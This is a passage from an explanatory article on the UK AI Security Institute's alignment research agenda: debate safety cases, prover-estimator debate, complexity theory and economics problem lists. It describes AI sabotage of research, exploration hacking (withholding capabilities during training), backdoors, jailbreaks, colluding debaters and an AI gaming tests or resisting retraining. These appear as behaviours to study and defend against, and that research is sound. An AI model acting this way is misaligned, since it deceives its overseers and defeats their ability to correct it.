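# The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda and the Alignment Project as lists of open problems

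## The Institute's 2025 agenda and how it finds open problems

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation in the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It tests advanced AI models before and after companies release them, briefs British and allied governments on its findings, and conducts and funds research on making AI safer. AISI's website lists a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. As Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, it has no legal power to make companies share their models, so its testing depends on their goodwill.

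In May 2025 the Institute published a research agenda covering all its teams, and a day later its Alignment Team published a companion post listing open problems. That summer the Institute launched the Alignment Project, an international grant fund with its own list of research questions in eleven fields.

### What the agenda covers

The agenda came out on 6 May 2025. In a statement reproduced in techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), the Institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, said one aim was to galvanise other research bodies. The document has two halves, research on risks and research on solutions. In the first half, AISI's *Our Research Agenda* lists six domains:

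- cyber misuse, meaning AI that helps people attack computer systems
- dual-use science, where the same scientific skill has beneficial and harmful applications
- criminal misuse
- autonomous systems, meaning AI that escapes control or does harm without meaningful human oversight
- societal resilience, which takes in overreliance on AI, market instability and other effects of wide adoption
- human influence, meaning manipulation, persuasion and deception

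Two measurement teams serve all of these domains. Science of Evaluations checks the quality of capability measurements, including the Institute's own. Capabilities Post-Training tries to get the best possible performance out of a model, so that tests do not underestimate what the model can do.

Three teams research solutions. Safeguard Analysis attacks and improves the defences that stop people from misusing a model. The Control team considers that a model may be working against its developer and looks for ways to contain it, for example by having a second model monitor it. The Alignment team tries to design AI systems that do not attempt harmful actions in the first place. AISI's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* argues for having both control and alignment, because control methods are not reliable once models become too capable for human auditors to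 cope with.

These teams were at very different stages in 2025. The cyber team had more than 80 automated evaluations and the autonomous systems team had a 50-task benchmark for self-replication, while the societal resilience team was new that year. The alignment entry opens by acknowledging that nobody knows how to reliably stop a sufficiently capable system from getting around its safeguards.

The Institute says that the sensitivity of its research prevents it from publishing the full scope of its methods and objectives. The agenda gives no details of its dual-use science work and lists only a sample of each team's future objectives. The Institute has published its alignment theory problems much more fully than the rest, probably in part because alignment theory contains little that would help an attacker.

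AISI names three ways its research should have an effect. It informs officials in Britain, the United States and elsewhere ("state awareness"). It turns findings into shared standards ("international protocols"). It also acts as an independent technical partner to AI companies, testing their models and telling them about weaknesses. The agenda briefly mentions another activity, identifying concrete research challenges and getting outsiders to work on them through "problem books and grants". Lists of open problems belong to this activity and do not fit neatly under the other three.

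### Four ideas the problems rest on

Developers steer today's models partly by reward. A person, or a model that imitates a person's judgement, rates the system's outputs, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. This method fails when tasks are too complex for people to judge efficiently. Scalable oversight refers to methods that would still reward the right behaviour on such tasks.

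Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, is one such method. Two AI systems argue about a question, a human judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. Suppose the question is whether a program too long for the judge to read is free of security flaws. One debater says it is, and the other points to a particular function. Each round narrows the argument until the judge only has to decide about a few lines of code. The hope is that honesty becomes the winning strategy, because a debater who lies faces an equally capable opponent who can win by exposing the lie. Irving joined the Institute as a research director in 2024 and later became its chief scientist, which partly explains why its alignment work began with debate.

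A safety case is an argument that people can safely use a system for a particular purpose, with evidence for each claim. Other safety-critical industries rely on them. Irving (2026) recalls in *Reflections on AISI* that the Institute set up a Safety Case Team in 2024 and later split it into several teams. A safety case sketch is a draft of the argument written before the evidence exists, with the missing parts marked.

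The fourth idea is the asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a system will have some property if a process such as training gets enough resources and converges. The proof doesn't show that any real training run meets these conditions, so convergence needs separate evidence. In the companion post, AISI's Alignment Team presents such guarantees as a middle course between experiments on current models, which may be too weak to establish that much stronger models are safe, and full formal verification, which may be too hard to achieve.

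### From a safety case to a research problem

The team starts with a proposed way of aligning AI systems and writes a safety case sketch for it, breaking the top claim ("this system is safe here") into smaller claims until each one could be supported by a definite piece of evidence. Then they look for the claims that lack this evidence. Where they can, they restate each gap as a problem in an established field such as complexity theory or game theory, so that a specialist can work on it without following the whole argument. Finally, they find and fund specialists who do not yet work on alignment.

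This is meant to help researchers coordinate. AISI observes that the usefulness of a piece of alignment research often depends on what other people are doing, and that researchers who cannot see the whole tend to choose problems that are elegant or easy to test. A shared map would let them work in parallel. The team thought most of its problems were modular enough for this, and that ten times as many theorists could work on the existing ones alone.

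Some safety engineers would object to the starting point. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) faults alignment safety cases, including those of the Institute's researchers, for borrowing the name of an established practice while departing from its substance. In older industries, a safety case starts from hazards and covers a system's whole life, whereas the alignment versions tend to justify a finished system at deployment. This matters most if a company offers such a case as grounds for releasing a model. A sketch that fails as assurance can still be useful for finding research problems, but one that starts from a training method will mostly reveal what that method lacks and can easily miss hazards unrelated to it.

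### The debate safety case

The first full application was Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They imagine a slightly superhuman AI agent doing AI research inside a company. The agent sits in a datacentre with no outside connection. Staff send it questions, it works for perhaps 12 hours (replacing one or two weeks of human labour) and returns something like a research paper, and the staff reset the datacentre. The fear is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results. To rule this out, a developer would have to defend four claims:

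1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium of the debate game, a state in which neither could gain by changing strategy alone.
2. Near such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment the error rate does not drift past a slightly larger bound, ε.
4. A system with error rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

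The first claim leads to the problem of exploration hacking. If training has levelled off, that suggests no small change would help either player, but a large change still might. A model might avoid certain actions during training so that training never reinforces them. For example, a debater could withhold a strong type of counterargument that it does not want humans to know about, and the reward curve would still flatten. Buhl and colleagues say that their choice of exploration hacking as the main danger is "mostly a hunch", and they leave the box for evidence blank. They want an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model is not passing up large rewards. One proposed test is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that it was not holding back. An advantage of this framing is that researchers only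 need to measure forgone reward, without defining "scheming". The problem is also on the Alignment Project's list, where AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* describes agents that strategically withhold capabilities during training to avoid unwanted updates.

For the second claim, the authors compare debate with an imaginary computation, M, that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and consults a simulated human judge at the end of every branch. They don't compare the system's answers directly with the truth, because people who could do that would not need debate. M would take too much computation to run. The claim then has two parts: debate gives the same answers as a slightly disturbed version of M, and those answers are mostly true.

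The first part fails if debaters can win with obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw neither debater can find in a reasonable time. The team hopes to solve this with prover-estimator debate, a protocol in which one player breaks a claim into parts and the other assigns them probabilities. The second part can fail if the argument is unstable, meaning that tiny changes in those probabilities flip the final answer, or if human judges make systematic errors. It can also fail because of the argument's form. For example, a debater might define a term differently in two subclaims, and a judge who sees only the ends of branches would not notice. The team expects getting good human input to be among the hardest parts of the whole case.

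The third claim depends on online training, in which the company keeps putting the agent's outputs through debate and retraining it while it works. This corrects errors on average, but it doesn't prevent a single answer from doing great damage before the next round of training. How to handle high-stakes settings is therefore an open problem. In those settings, a developer would need some other assurance that a model that behaves well in training will continue to do so afterwards.

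The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions the agent is expected to take and how many successful sabotage requires. Suppose sabotage takes Z bad actions, and the agent takes n actions in a run with an error rate of ε. The expected number of bad actions is then εn. With made-up figures, 10,000 actions and an error rate of 0.1% give an expected 10 errors, which is tolerable if sabotage takes hundreds. The authors cautiously assume that every error is the worst one possible, but they also need each run to be isolated from the others, since errors could otherwise add up across runs.

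Their more formal version bounds the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, by a quantity of order

ρk√T + ρε′T

where ρ is the most that any single decision can cost and k is the delay before retraining. Dividing by T gives an average loss per decision of about ρk/√T + ρε′. The first term shrinks as deployment goes on. The second never does. Whatever error debate training leaves behind is permanent, and it is acceptable only where ρ is small.

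It is still unclear what counts as an "action". A subtler worry is that outputs containing no false statements could together push research in a bad direction, and this became the problem of "unexploitable search". Buhl and colleagues conclude that the overall argument is not strong with current techniques.

### Eliciting bad contexts

The best worked example of turning a gap into a stand-alone problem predates the agenda. In January 2025, *Eliciting bad contexts* (Irving, Bloom and Korbak, 2025) described an AI agent that behaves innocently in some context A, while in some sense "knowing" of a related context B in which it would insert a backdoor into code or tell a lie. The problem is to find B given A. A context here is the text that the model receives, so B is a string that makes the model misbehave. A candidate is easy to check by running the model on it, but finding one is hard, and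 the authors presume that it takes white-box methods, which use the model's internal activations and weights.

A solution would fill the gap in the argument for the first claim of the debate case. If a debater systematically avoids a counterargument that would change who wins, the position in which someone makes that counterargument is a bad context for the current winner, and a method for eliciting bad contexts would find it. If the method takes a lot of compute, the developer could run it occasionally and train classifiers that need less compute on the results. The method would also help with control by finding inputs that lead a monitoring model to overlook an attack.

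Bloom thought that combining two existing techniques was promising. One uses a single prompt to find hidden behaviours in a model, represented as directions in its internal activity. The other optimises a piece of text until it activates a chosen direction as strongly as possible. Together they might make it possible to find the text that triggers a hidden behaviour. The authors said that none of the approaches worked yet.

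The hardest objection in the comments concerned jailbreaks, inputs that an attacker crafts to make a model misbehave. With enough optimisation, an attacker can make almost any language model say almost anything; a commenter cited a result in which controlling a single input position was enough to dictate about 124 tokens of output half the time. If so, every model has bad contexts, and finding one reveals nothing about the model's intentions. The commenter suggested looking for sustained chains of bad outputs instead of isolated ones. The reply was that this might be part of a definition, but that a strong jailbreak could also cause such a chain. The important question is whether the model would produce bad outputs "of its own accord", on inputs that nobody designed to cause them, and there was still no precise definition of that.

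Another commenter proposed restricting the search to plausible inputs. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026), which Bloom co-authored, takes a similar approach. It introduces a benchmark for methods that change a prompt to trigger a target behaviour while keeping the text fluent. It also improves an existing search method by adding help from a language model and from a diffusion model that fills in missing text. Requiring fluency excludes the gibberish that automated attacks often produce, but not a well-written jailbreak, so the problem of definition remains.

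In the Alignment Team's view, the example showed how a good subproblem helps researchers in different fields. It gives interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of models, a target that does not require them to explain an entire network, and it lets debate researchers continue their own work on the assumption that someone else will solve it.

### The list of open problems

The companion post lists seven empirical and seven theoretical problems, and AISI conceded that many were not yet concrete enough to work on. The table groups the problems by which claim in the debate case each would mainly support.

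| Problem | Kind | Task | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate effectiveness | Empirical | Run debates with people or current models and see whether the game works | 1, 2 |
| Model organisms | Empirical | Train models to exploration hack on purpose, then try to prevent it | 1 |
| Measuring exploration hacking | Empirical | Estimate how much reward a model is passing up | 1 |
| Testing unexploitable search | Empirical | Give a model a task and a hidden bad objective, and test ways of randomising away the second | 4 |
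| Stability analysis | Empirical | Make small changes and see whether outputs change | 2 |
| Obfuscated arguments | Empirical | Build a dataset to see whether they arise in real AI debates | 2 |
| Human input | Empirical | Design and test ways for people to judge subclaims | 2 |
| Prover-estimator details | Theoretical | For example, lower the accuracy with which the prover must estimate probabilities | 2 |
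| Stability thresholds | Theoretical | Turn unstable computations into stable ones, in natural language | 2 |
| Deliberate mistakes | Theoretical | Show that avoiding only intentional mistakes takes less stability | 2 |
| Honesty | Theoretical | Define it formally, as something weaker than correctness | 2 |
| Unexploitable search | Theoretical | Define it formally and find an algorithm | 4 |
| Systematic human error | Theoretical | Design debates that withstand it | 2 |
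| Bad contexts | Theoretical | Use learning theory to ask what change in training data would elicit a behaviour | 1 |

More than half of the list concerns the second claim, that the game rewards the truth. No entry is about online training, which supports the third claim, although the post discusses that training elsewhere as an open problem. The first empirical entry raises a basic question that experiments have only partly answered. Buhl and colleagues report that debate has helped judges in experiments where the debaters had information the judges lacked, but that this result has not so far carried over to settings with little or no such gap. A superhuman system's advantage may lie more in ability than in access to documents, so the favourable experiments do not settle whether debate would help in judging such a system.

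### Honesty first, and the trouble with fuzzy notions

All of this work aims to make systems honest, which is a narrower goal than making them aligned. AISI started with honesty partly because it is probably necessary for a superintelligent system to be safe. A deceptive system could hide what its overseers most need to know, and many routes to large-scale harm involve deception. An honest system would also be immediately useful, because people could ask it whether a plan might cause harm or use it to work on the rest of alignment without fear of sabotage. The team also thought honesty was more tractable than other goals because it is relatively easy to define and sometimes possible to verify.

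The sketch simplifies by treating honesty as giving correct answers. This is a stricter requirement, since an honest system can be mistaken. A formal definition of honesty is on the list because a weaker requirement might need less stability and less computing power. The team also accepted that honesty would not be enough for AI systems that do alignment research, because they could be honest but wrong.

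A commenter on the post did not expect debate to work out, but welcomed the list because many of its problems would be useful even without debate. The commenter sorted the problems into theorems about debate and attempts to formalise fuzzy notions, and thought a third kind was missing, which would cover how to build up a fuzzy notion safely, or obtain it from some other learned process, when it is too large to formalise before applying it. The commenter gave systematic human error as an example, and asked which errors would not count as systematic under a detailed enough model of a person.

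The team replied that the sorting was reasonable. On the example, they said that a protocol does not need to define systematic error. It can assume that people are wrong on some unknown fraction ε of queries, check whether an adversary who chose those queries could flip the answer, and report uncertainty if so. The team acknowledged that this is still a big assumption about humans, though weaker than assuming that their errors are unbiased.

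This is a good answer on human error because it replaces a concept nobody can define with a number that a proof can use. It works less well for a notion like "sound research judgement", where there may be no agreed set of right answers. A year later, that difficulty had become central to the discussion. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes many fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, and that AI systems doing such research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments without intending to deceive. According to the accompanying post, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, debate may not help with these tasks because existing protocols have no good way of combining correlated evidence.

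## The complexity theory problems

Many of the gaps in the debate safety case became problems in computational complexity theory, which studies what computers can work out with limited time and memory. The field suits the task because many of its results concern a weak verifier dealing with a stronger party it has no reason to trust. For example, checking a completed sudoku takes a minute even if solving it took hours, so a solver can convince someone who could never have solved it. NP is the class of problems with short, quickly checkable proofs.

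Adding a second strong party to argue the other side lets the same verifier judge much harder problems. In a 2018 paper on debate, Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with polynomial time (time that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size) can decide everything in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory, and most theorists believe it is far larger than NP. In *Computational Complexity Theory*, its problem list for the field, AISI asks when oversight protocols have good equilibria, when they are provably impossible and how large their errors can be.

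These proofs treat human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers short questions correctly in one step. An AI system's argument is then a long computation that occasionally queries the oracle. The 2018 result also assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, which no real model has, and that assumption proved very important.

### Obfuscated arguments

In one example, a debater argues for a false conclusion in 1,000 steps, exactly one of which is false. The judge can check any single step but doesn't have time to check them all. The opponent picks one of ten blocks of 100 steps, then one of the ten blocks of 10 steps inside it, then a single step for the judge to check. An opponent who knows where the false step is always wins. An opponent who knows only that one exists has to guess, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. If the guess is wrong, the judge sees a sound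 step and rewards the debater who argued for the false conclusion.

Beth Barnes discovered the problem at OpenAI in experiments with people. As Irving recounted to 80,000 Hours in 2026, human debaters argued about the answers to physics problems before a judge who had not seen the problems. Barnes found and fixed several flaws in the rules but could not fix this one. A liar would make a complicated argument with many parts. The honest debater could only object that there was probably a flaw somewhere, and the liar would reply that an opponent who knew of a flaw ought to be able to point it out.

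*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a cleaner example. Let x be the product of two large random primes. A standard test quickly shows that x is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors on an ordinary computer. A dishonest debater claims that x is prime, divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals, and says of each interval that it contains no factor of x. Both debaters can run the test and know that at least one of these statements is false, but neither can tell which.

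An earlier protocol, doubly-efficient debate, avoids the problem by making debaters write out the whole argument. For a large piece of software, they would have to document every part in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance, which loses much of debate's appeal. Irving thinks any other scalable oversight method could also run into obfuscated arguments, including methods in which a model critiques its own outputs.

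### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed which player has to locate the error. The prover makes an argument, as before. Its opponent, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true, and the prover then has to find a probability that is wrong and say in which direction. A debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
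2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the question into a small number of subclaims, q.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A trusted random draw picks one combination according to those probabilities, and the protocol works out what the answer to the question would be in that case. If the prover was right about the direction of the estimator's error, it gains on average in proportion to the gap between the old probability and the new one.
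5. The prover picks a subclaim, and the players repeat steps 2 to 4 on it.
6. After d rounds, the human judge answers the last and smallest question directly, and the players settle the final bet against that answer.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains, and the stakes rise every round. The prover also receives a small reward at the start if its answer matches one drawn at random using the estimator's first probability.

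In the 1,000-step argument, the estimator knows that the conclusion is false and gives it a probability of zero, so the prover doesn't get the opening payment. The estimator also reports that exactly one of the ten blocks is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, which makes each block 90% likely to be sound. If the prover doesn't know where the flaw is and bets that 90% is too low for one of the blocks, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, for an average of zero. Betting that 90% is too high also averages zero. To profit, the prover would have to know more about the flaw's location than the estimator does.

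### What the theorem proves

The main theorem has two halves. An honest prover can guarantee itself an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however much computing power the estimator has. Against any prover at all, there is an estimator with a limited amount of extra computing power that holds the average payoff to

P(correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η

where P(correct) is the probability that the prover's answers are right and η is an error that can be made small at a price in computing power. A prover that is right half the time therefore earns little more than half as much as an honest one.

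The guarantee for the honest prover requires that the prover can answer every subclaim in its own argument and that the argument is ρ-stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the overall verdict is wrong with probability at most ρε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies find effective. To overturn the majority, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong. If a random quarter are wrong, each favourable study has a 1 in 4 chance of being wrong, but the verdict is certain to flip, so ρ is 4.

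By contrast, consider a chain of ten steps that all have to hold. If one random step fails, each step has a 1 in 10 chance of being the one, but the conclusion always fails, so ρ is 10. The number of debates needed to get a useful training signal grows as ρ^d. Up to a constant factor, three rounds of ten subclaims need about 64 debates for an argument as stable as the drug example and about 1,000 for the strict chain, the same as guessing at random. The protocol therefore helps little with arguments that have no redundancy, such as mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could hand those to Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and use debate for the rest.

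Unstable arguments do not let a dishonest prover win, but an honest prover loses if it has only unstable arguments for a true claim. This makes the developer's system less useful but does not reduce its safety.

A second theorem describes what training would lead to. If the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds as well as it can, the prover's answers are correct with probability above 1 − 5ε in every approximate equilibrium. Reaching 95% accuracy with ρ = 4 and three rounds requires that stability and the prover's ability to answer its own subclaims each fail on at most about 1 question in 25,000.

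The July 2026 revision of the paper also corrects the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which was wrong because it defined stability using conditional probabilities of subclaims. Three of the authors found the mistake and repaired the proof with a definition based on each subclaim's overall probability.

### Problems that follow from the assumptions

Several entries on AISI's list follow directly from these conditions. The most obvious is the estimator's extra computing power. The theorem allows it a circuit whose size grows as q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η², where n is the length of the question and each gate can call on the prover. The factor 2^(3q) is 512 with three subclaims per round and about a billion with ten. The error η must also be smaller than the honest payoff, which is 1/256 in the example above, so 1/η² multiplies the size by more than 65,000. This is an upper bound, and a trained estimator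 might need far less. AISI asks researchers to remove one of these factors or show that it is unavoidable, and to look for protocols in which the players need less computing power.

The exponential factor appears because the estimator has to write down a probability for each of the 2^q combinations of answers. AISI's list refers to the earlier preprint and attributes the factor to that version's definition of stability. The definition has since changed, but the factor remains.

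Finding the estimator is a harder problem. The proof starts with one that assigns every combination the same probability. Whenever a test available to the prover can distinguish the estimator's probabilities from the true ones, the proof adjusts them in the direction the test reveals. The adjustments must stop after a limited number of steps, so the finished estimator is small. But each step uses the true answers, which would take exponential time to compute. The proof therefore shows that a good estimator exists but gives no practical way to build one. AISI suspects that the exponential time is necessary and asks for a proof or a counterexample, along with natural assumptions that would avoid it. The hope is that ordinary training will find a good estimator in practice, which has to be tested empirically.

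A third group of problems concerns stability. AISI expects most real arguments to have at least one unstable point. For example, if a debater misinterprets the question at the start, all the evidence gathered afterwards is worthless. Engineers build reliable computers from unreliable parts by adding redundancy, and AISI would like theorems showing how to do the same for arguments in ordinary language. Irving has pointed out that algebraic encodings offer an easy way to cheat. They can make any claim stable by spreading it over many redundant pieces of evidence, but the prover would no longer know how to answer the pieces. The condition that the prover can answer its own subclaims rules this out.

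The honest prover must also estimate probabilities accurately enough to identify where the estimator is most wrong, and AISI asks whether less accuracy would be enough. Finally, the new protocol drops the counterarguments of the original debate game. The estimator can assign a claim a low probability but cannot argue against it. AISI asks for a protocol that restores counterarguments without making obfuscation possible again.

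### Independence of evidence

Redundancy helps only if the pieces of evidence do not all fail together. Suppose the odds that a system is safe start at 1 to 100, and an AI produces five pieces of evidence, each three times as likely to appear if the system is safe as if it is not. If the five are independent, they multiply the odds by 3⁵, giving 243 to 100, or a probability of about 71%. If all five restate the same experiment, they multiply the odds by 3 only once, and the probability is about 3%. If the five come from three independent sources, it is about 21%. A judge who cannot tell these cases apart could be badly overconfident, and an AI system seeking approval would have an incentive to present one finding in five ways.

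AISI asks how to recognise independence in practice, and suggests starting with engineering, mathematics and scientific research. It expects the right notion of independence to differ between empirical evidence, such as results from a large database, and conceptual arguments. It also asks whether debate could settle questions about independence itself. Human judges add to the difficulty because they have similar biases, which makes a panel less of a safeguard than it would be if their biases were independent.

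The corrected theorem requires a weaker assumption here than AISI's list implies. The list refers to the earlier preprint's assumption that evidence is uncorrelated, but the new definition of stability allows any correlation between errors in the subclaims, as long as each error is rare. If five studies rely on the same source, they are all wrong when it is wrong, so the verdict is exactly as reliable as that source. The theorem still holds, but applying it requires an estimate of how likely the source is to be wrong, and the number of studies does not help with this.

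### Honesty, hidden choices, backdoors and coincidences

The theorems for prover-estimator debate are about correct answers, and AISI notes that they guarantee nothing about the output when a question has no perfect answer. A formal notion of honesty would at least ensure that the model gives its best guess. AISI's first attempt at a definition calls a model honest if no small computation built on the model's own abilities can tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones much better than chance. Under this definition, an honest model can still make mistakes, but not ones it could easily have recognised.

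Unexploitable search deals with tasks with many acceptable answers. If a company asks an AI system for a research plan and 1,000 plans would earn the same reward, the system can choose one that also serves its own purpose, such as leaving a weakness to exploit later. One idea is to narrow the choice at random by running each plan's text through a hash function, which turns text into a scrambled number, and accepting only plans that produce a particular value. With a 10-bit hash, only about 1 text in 1,000 qualifies. But the system could keep its preferred plan and reword it about 1,000 times until the hash came out right. The restriction would have to apply to the plan's substance, not its wording, and it is unclear how to separate the two. AISI also asks whether one could prove that a system is choosing arbitrarily among equally good options.

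A backdoor is a modification that makes a model behave differently on a particular input, the trigger. It may be impossible to detect before someone supplies the trigger. AISI asks when defence is possible, and in particular whether there is a natural class of functions that can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently from examples. If so, defending a model would not require being able to reproduce it. A related proposal is to treat a partly understood neural network as a small circuit that calls heuristic functions nobody understands. Most encryption needs large circuits, so known results on how well backdoors can be hidden might change if the top-level circuit has to be small. That restriction might also make it easier to find contexts in which a model behaves badly.

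Heuristic arguments would cover claims too messy to prove, such as an estimate of how often a model will fail in a rare way. The aim is to make informal reasoning precise enough for a machine to check, even if no person can follow it. Here AISI asks for a proof of the computational no-coincidence conjecture, which Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center formulated in 2025. The idea behind it is that any outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason.

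Neyman's version concerns reversible circuits, which turn a string of 3n bits into another string of 3n bits and never send two inputs to the same output. When n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and a random circuit sends each of them to an output that also ends in ten zeros with probability 1 in 1,024. The expected number of such cases is about 1,000, so a circuit with none is an extraordinary coincidence. The conjecture is that there is a fast checking procedure that accepts at least one short explanation for each circuit with no such cases, but accepts no explanation for 99% of random circuits. The explanation doesn't have to be a full proof, because the checker may be wrong about some circuits. If the conjecture is true, researchers could hope for short, checkable explanations of surprising regularities in neural networks, although finding them might still be hard.

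### Experiments on debate

In most of the experiments with results favourable to debate, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Weaker models acting as judges answered 76% of the questions correctly, compared with 48% without a debate, and human judges answered 88% correctly, compared with 60%.

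These results provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments. Irving thinks the experiments since Barnes's have been too underpowered to detect the problem, and that researchers need more human trials and datasets designed to provoke it. He also told 80,000 Hours that current models lose accuracy after a couple of turns of debate, whereas people can argue for hours and make dozens of points. An experiment may therefore fail because the debaters are weak, or succeed because the debate is too short for obfuscation to develop.

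*Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, November 2026) reported a less favourable result. It tested debate on a benchmark in which a judge sees the code of an AI safety research project and has to decide whether someone has subtly sabotaged it, a task people do poorly at. Debate gave little or no benefit over a single model judging alone. Running many agents in parallel, each looking for one specific kind of sabotage, did better by about 0.09 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the difference was within the noise. The project is still under way. Its results so far are evidence against debate being useful straight away for checking AI-written research. They aren't direct evidence against the theorems, which concern what happens when developers train models to win debates, because the project tested whether debate helps a judge.

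### Yudkowsky and Irving

In August 2026 Irving, by then at a new organisation called Resolution, debated scalable oversight for 90 minutes with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to argue that superhuman AI would be extremely dangerous. According to the *Transcript* that gustaf (2026) published, Yudkowsky opened by saying that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them could align a superintelligence. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

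In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky objected to methods like debate on the grounds that sufficiently capable AI systems could coordinate by reasoning about each other's code, so people could not rely on playing them off against each other. The theorems on prover-estimator debate do not answer this objection, because they describe an equilibrium in which each player pursues its own reward. Under the theorems' conditions, two players who regularly colluded on wrong answers would be outside that equilibrium, so at least one of them could get more reward by changing its strategy. Whether training would lead it to do so is a separate problem. In its list, AISI makes a related request for a protocol that provably prevents exploration hacking, in which a single debater holds back its best answer.

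Irving told 80,000 Hours that there is no good solution to obfuscated arguments and that none of the oversight methods now in use definitely works at scale. He still thinks the theory is worth pursuing because experiments on today's models cannot show what happens beyond human ability, whereas a mathematical model can at least represent it and may show which algorithms fail there. He also expects AI to speed up theory more than experimental work, because a computer can check a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues credit the proof checker Lean with exposing gaps in Irving's understanding of earlier versions of their proof.

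That advantage applies to only part of the list. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, so it could check a tighter bound on the estimator's size or a proof of the no-coincidence conjecture. For honesty, independence and unexploitable search, AISI is still asking for the right definitions, and someone has to judge whether a proposed definition captures what people care about.

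## The problems in economics and nine other fields

Complexity theory is one of eleven fields on the Alignment Project's list. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* (Hilton, 2025) lists them in this order, which runs roughly from theory to experiment: information theory and cryptography, computational complexity theory, economics and game theory, probabilistic methods, learning theory, reinforcement learning, cognitive science, interpretability, benchmark design, post-training and elicitation, and AI control. Most entries contain a summary of the problem, a reason why it matters, some smaller problems to start on and suggested reading.

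Economists have long studied how to get good results from people who know more than their employers and want something different. AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* lists 14 problems under four headings, and treats an AI system as an agent pursuing its own goals. AISI hopes that a safety method that works against such an agent in theory will keep working as real systems become more capable.

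### Information design

Information design studies what an informed party reveals to someone who must act on it. A standard example comes from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). A prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. The judge wants correct verdicts, and convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but must report all the results.

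Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty. Without an investigation, the judge acquits all 100. A perfect investigation would lead to 30 convictions. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Each of these 60 defendants is then exactly 50% likely to be guilty, and the judge convicts them all. The judge reasons perfectly and knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, but still gains nothing from it. Acquitting everyone gives 70 correct verdicts, and so does following the investigation (30 convictions and 40 acquittals).

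AISI asks whether the receiver could change the rules so that a deceptive sender does best by revealing more information. In this example, committing in advance to a higher standard of proof would help the judge. With a threshold of 75%, the prosecutor could incriminate only 10 innocent people, and 90 verdicts would be correct. The commitment is hard to keep, because a judge who believes that a defendant is 60% likely to be guilty does better by convicting.

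Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, studied a larger version of the problem. An AI sees a string of ones and zeros that a person has to guess, and it wants the person to guess "one" as often as possible. The courtroom example is the case of a single digit. They proved that when the AI sends whatever messages suit it best, the person gets at most 1.5 times as many digits right as by guessing without help. They also found a six-digit example where the ratio is 39/31, or about 1.26, so the true limit lies between these figures. If the digits are independent, the person gains nothing, just like the judge, so in this model a misaligned adviser is useful only where the facts are correlated.

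Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender cannot distort or conceal the results of the investigation, but a real AI system might do both. Its goals can also change, because developers can retrain it if they dislike its answers, whereas the prosecutor always wants convictions. An AI that knows this might choose its answers partly to avoid retraining, and might behave well in training only for that reason. AISI asks how this would affect debate.

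Chen and colleagues (2024) model an AI whose imperfect memory prevents it from being sure whether it is in a test. Fudenberg and Liang (2025) summarise the result in *Friend or Foe*: with enough tests, the developer gets the best possible outcome, because a misaligned AI either slips up eventually or behaves well to avoid detection. This is encouraging only as long as the AI has trouble telling tests from real use.

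Partial success in alignment training might help less than one would expect. Kamenica and Gentzkow found that bringing two parties' preferences closer together can reduce how much information passes between them. AISI also raises the problem of predictions that affect what they predict. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail may lead depositors to withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. A system rewarded for accuracy would have reason to choose forecasts that make themselves true, and it is unclear what developers should reward instead.

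### Robust mechanism design

Mechanism design studies rules and payments that lead self-interested agents to do what the designer wants. The usual theory assumes that the designer knows what the agent can do. Robust mechanism design drops such assumptions, which makes it attractive for AI systems that may develop abilities nobody anticipated.

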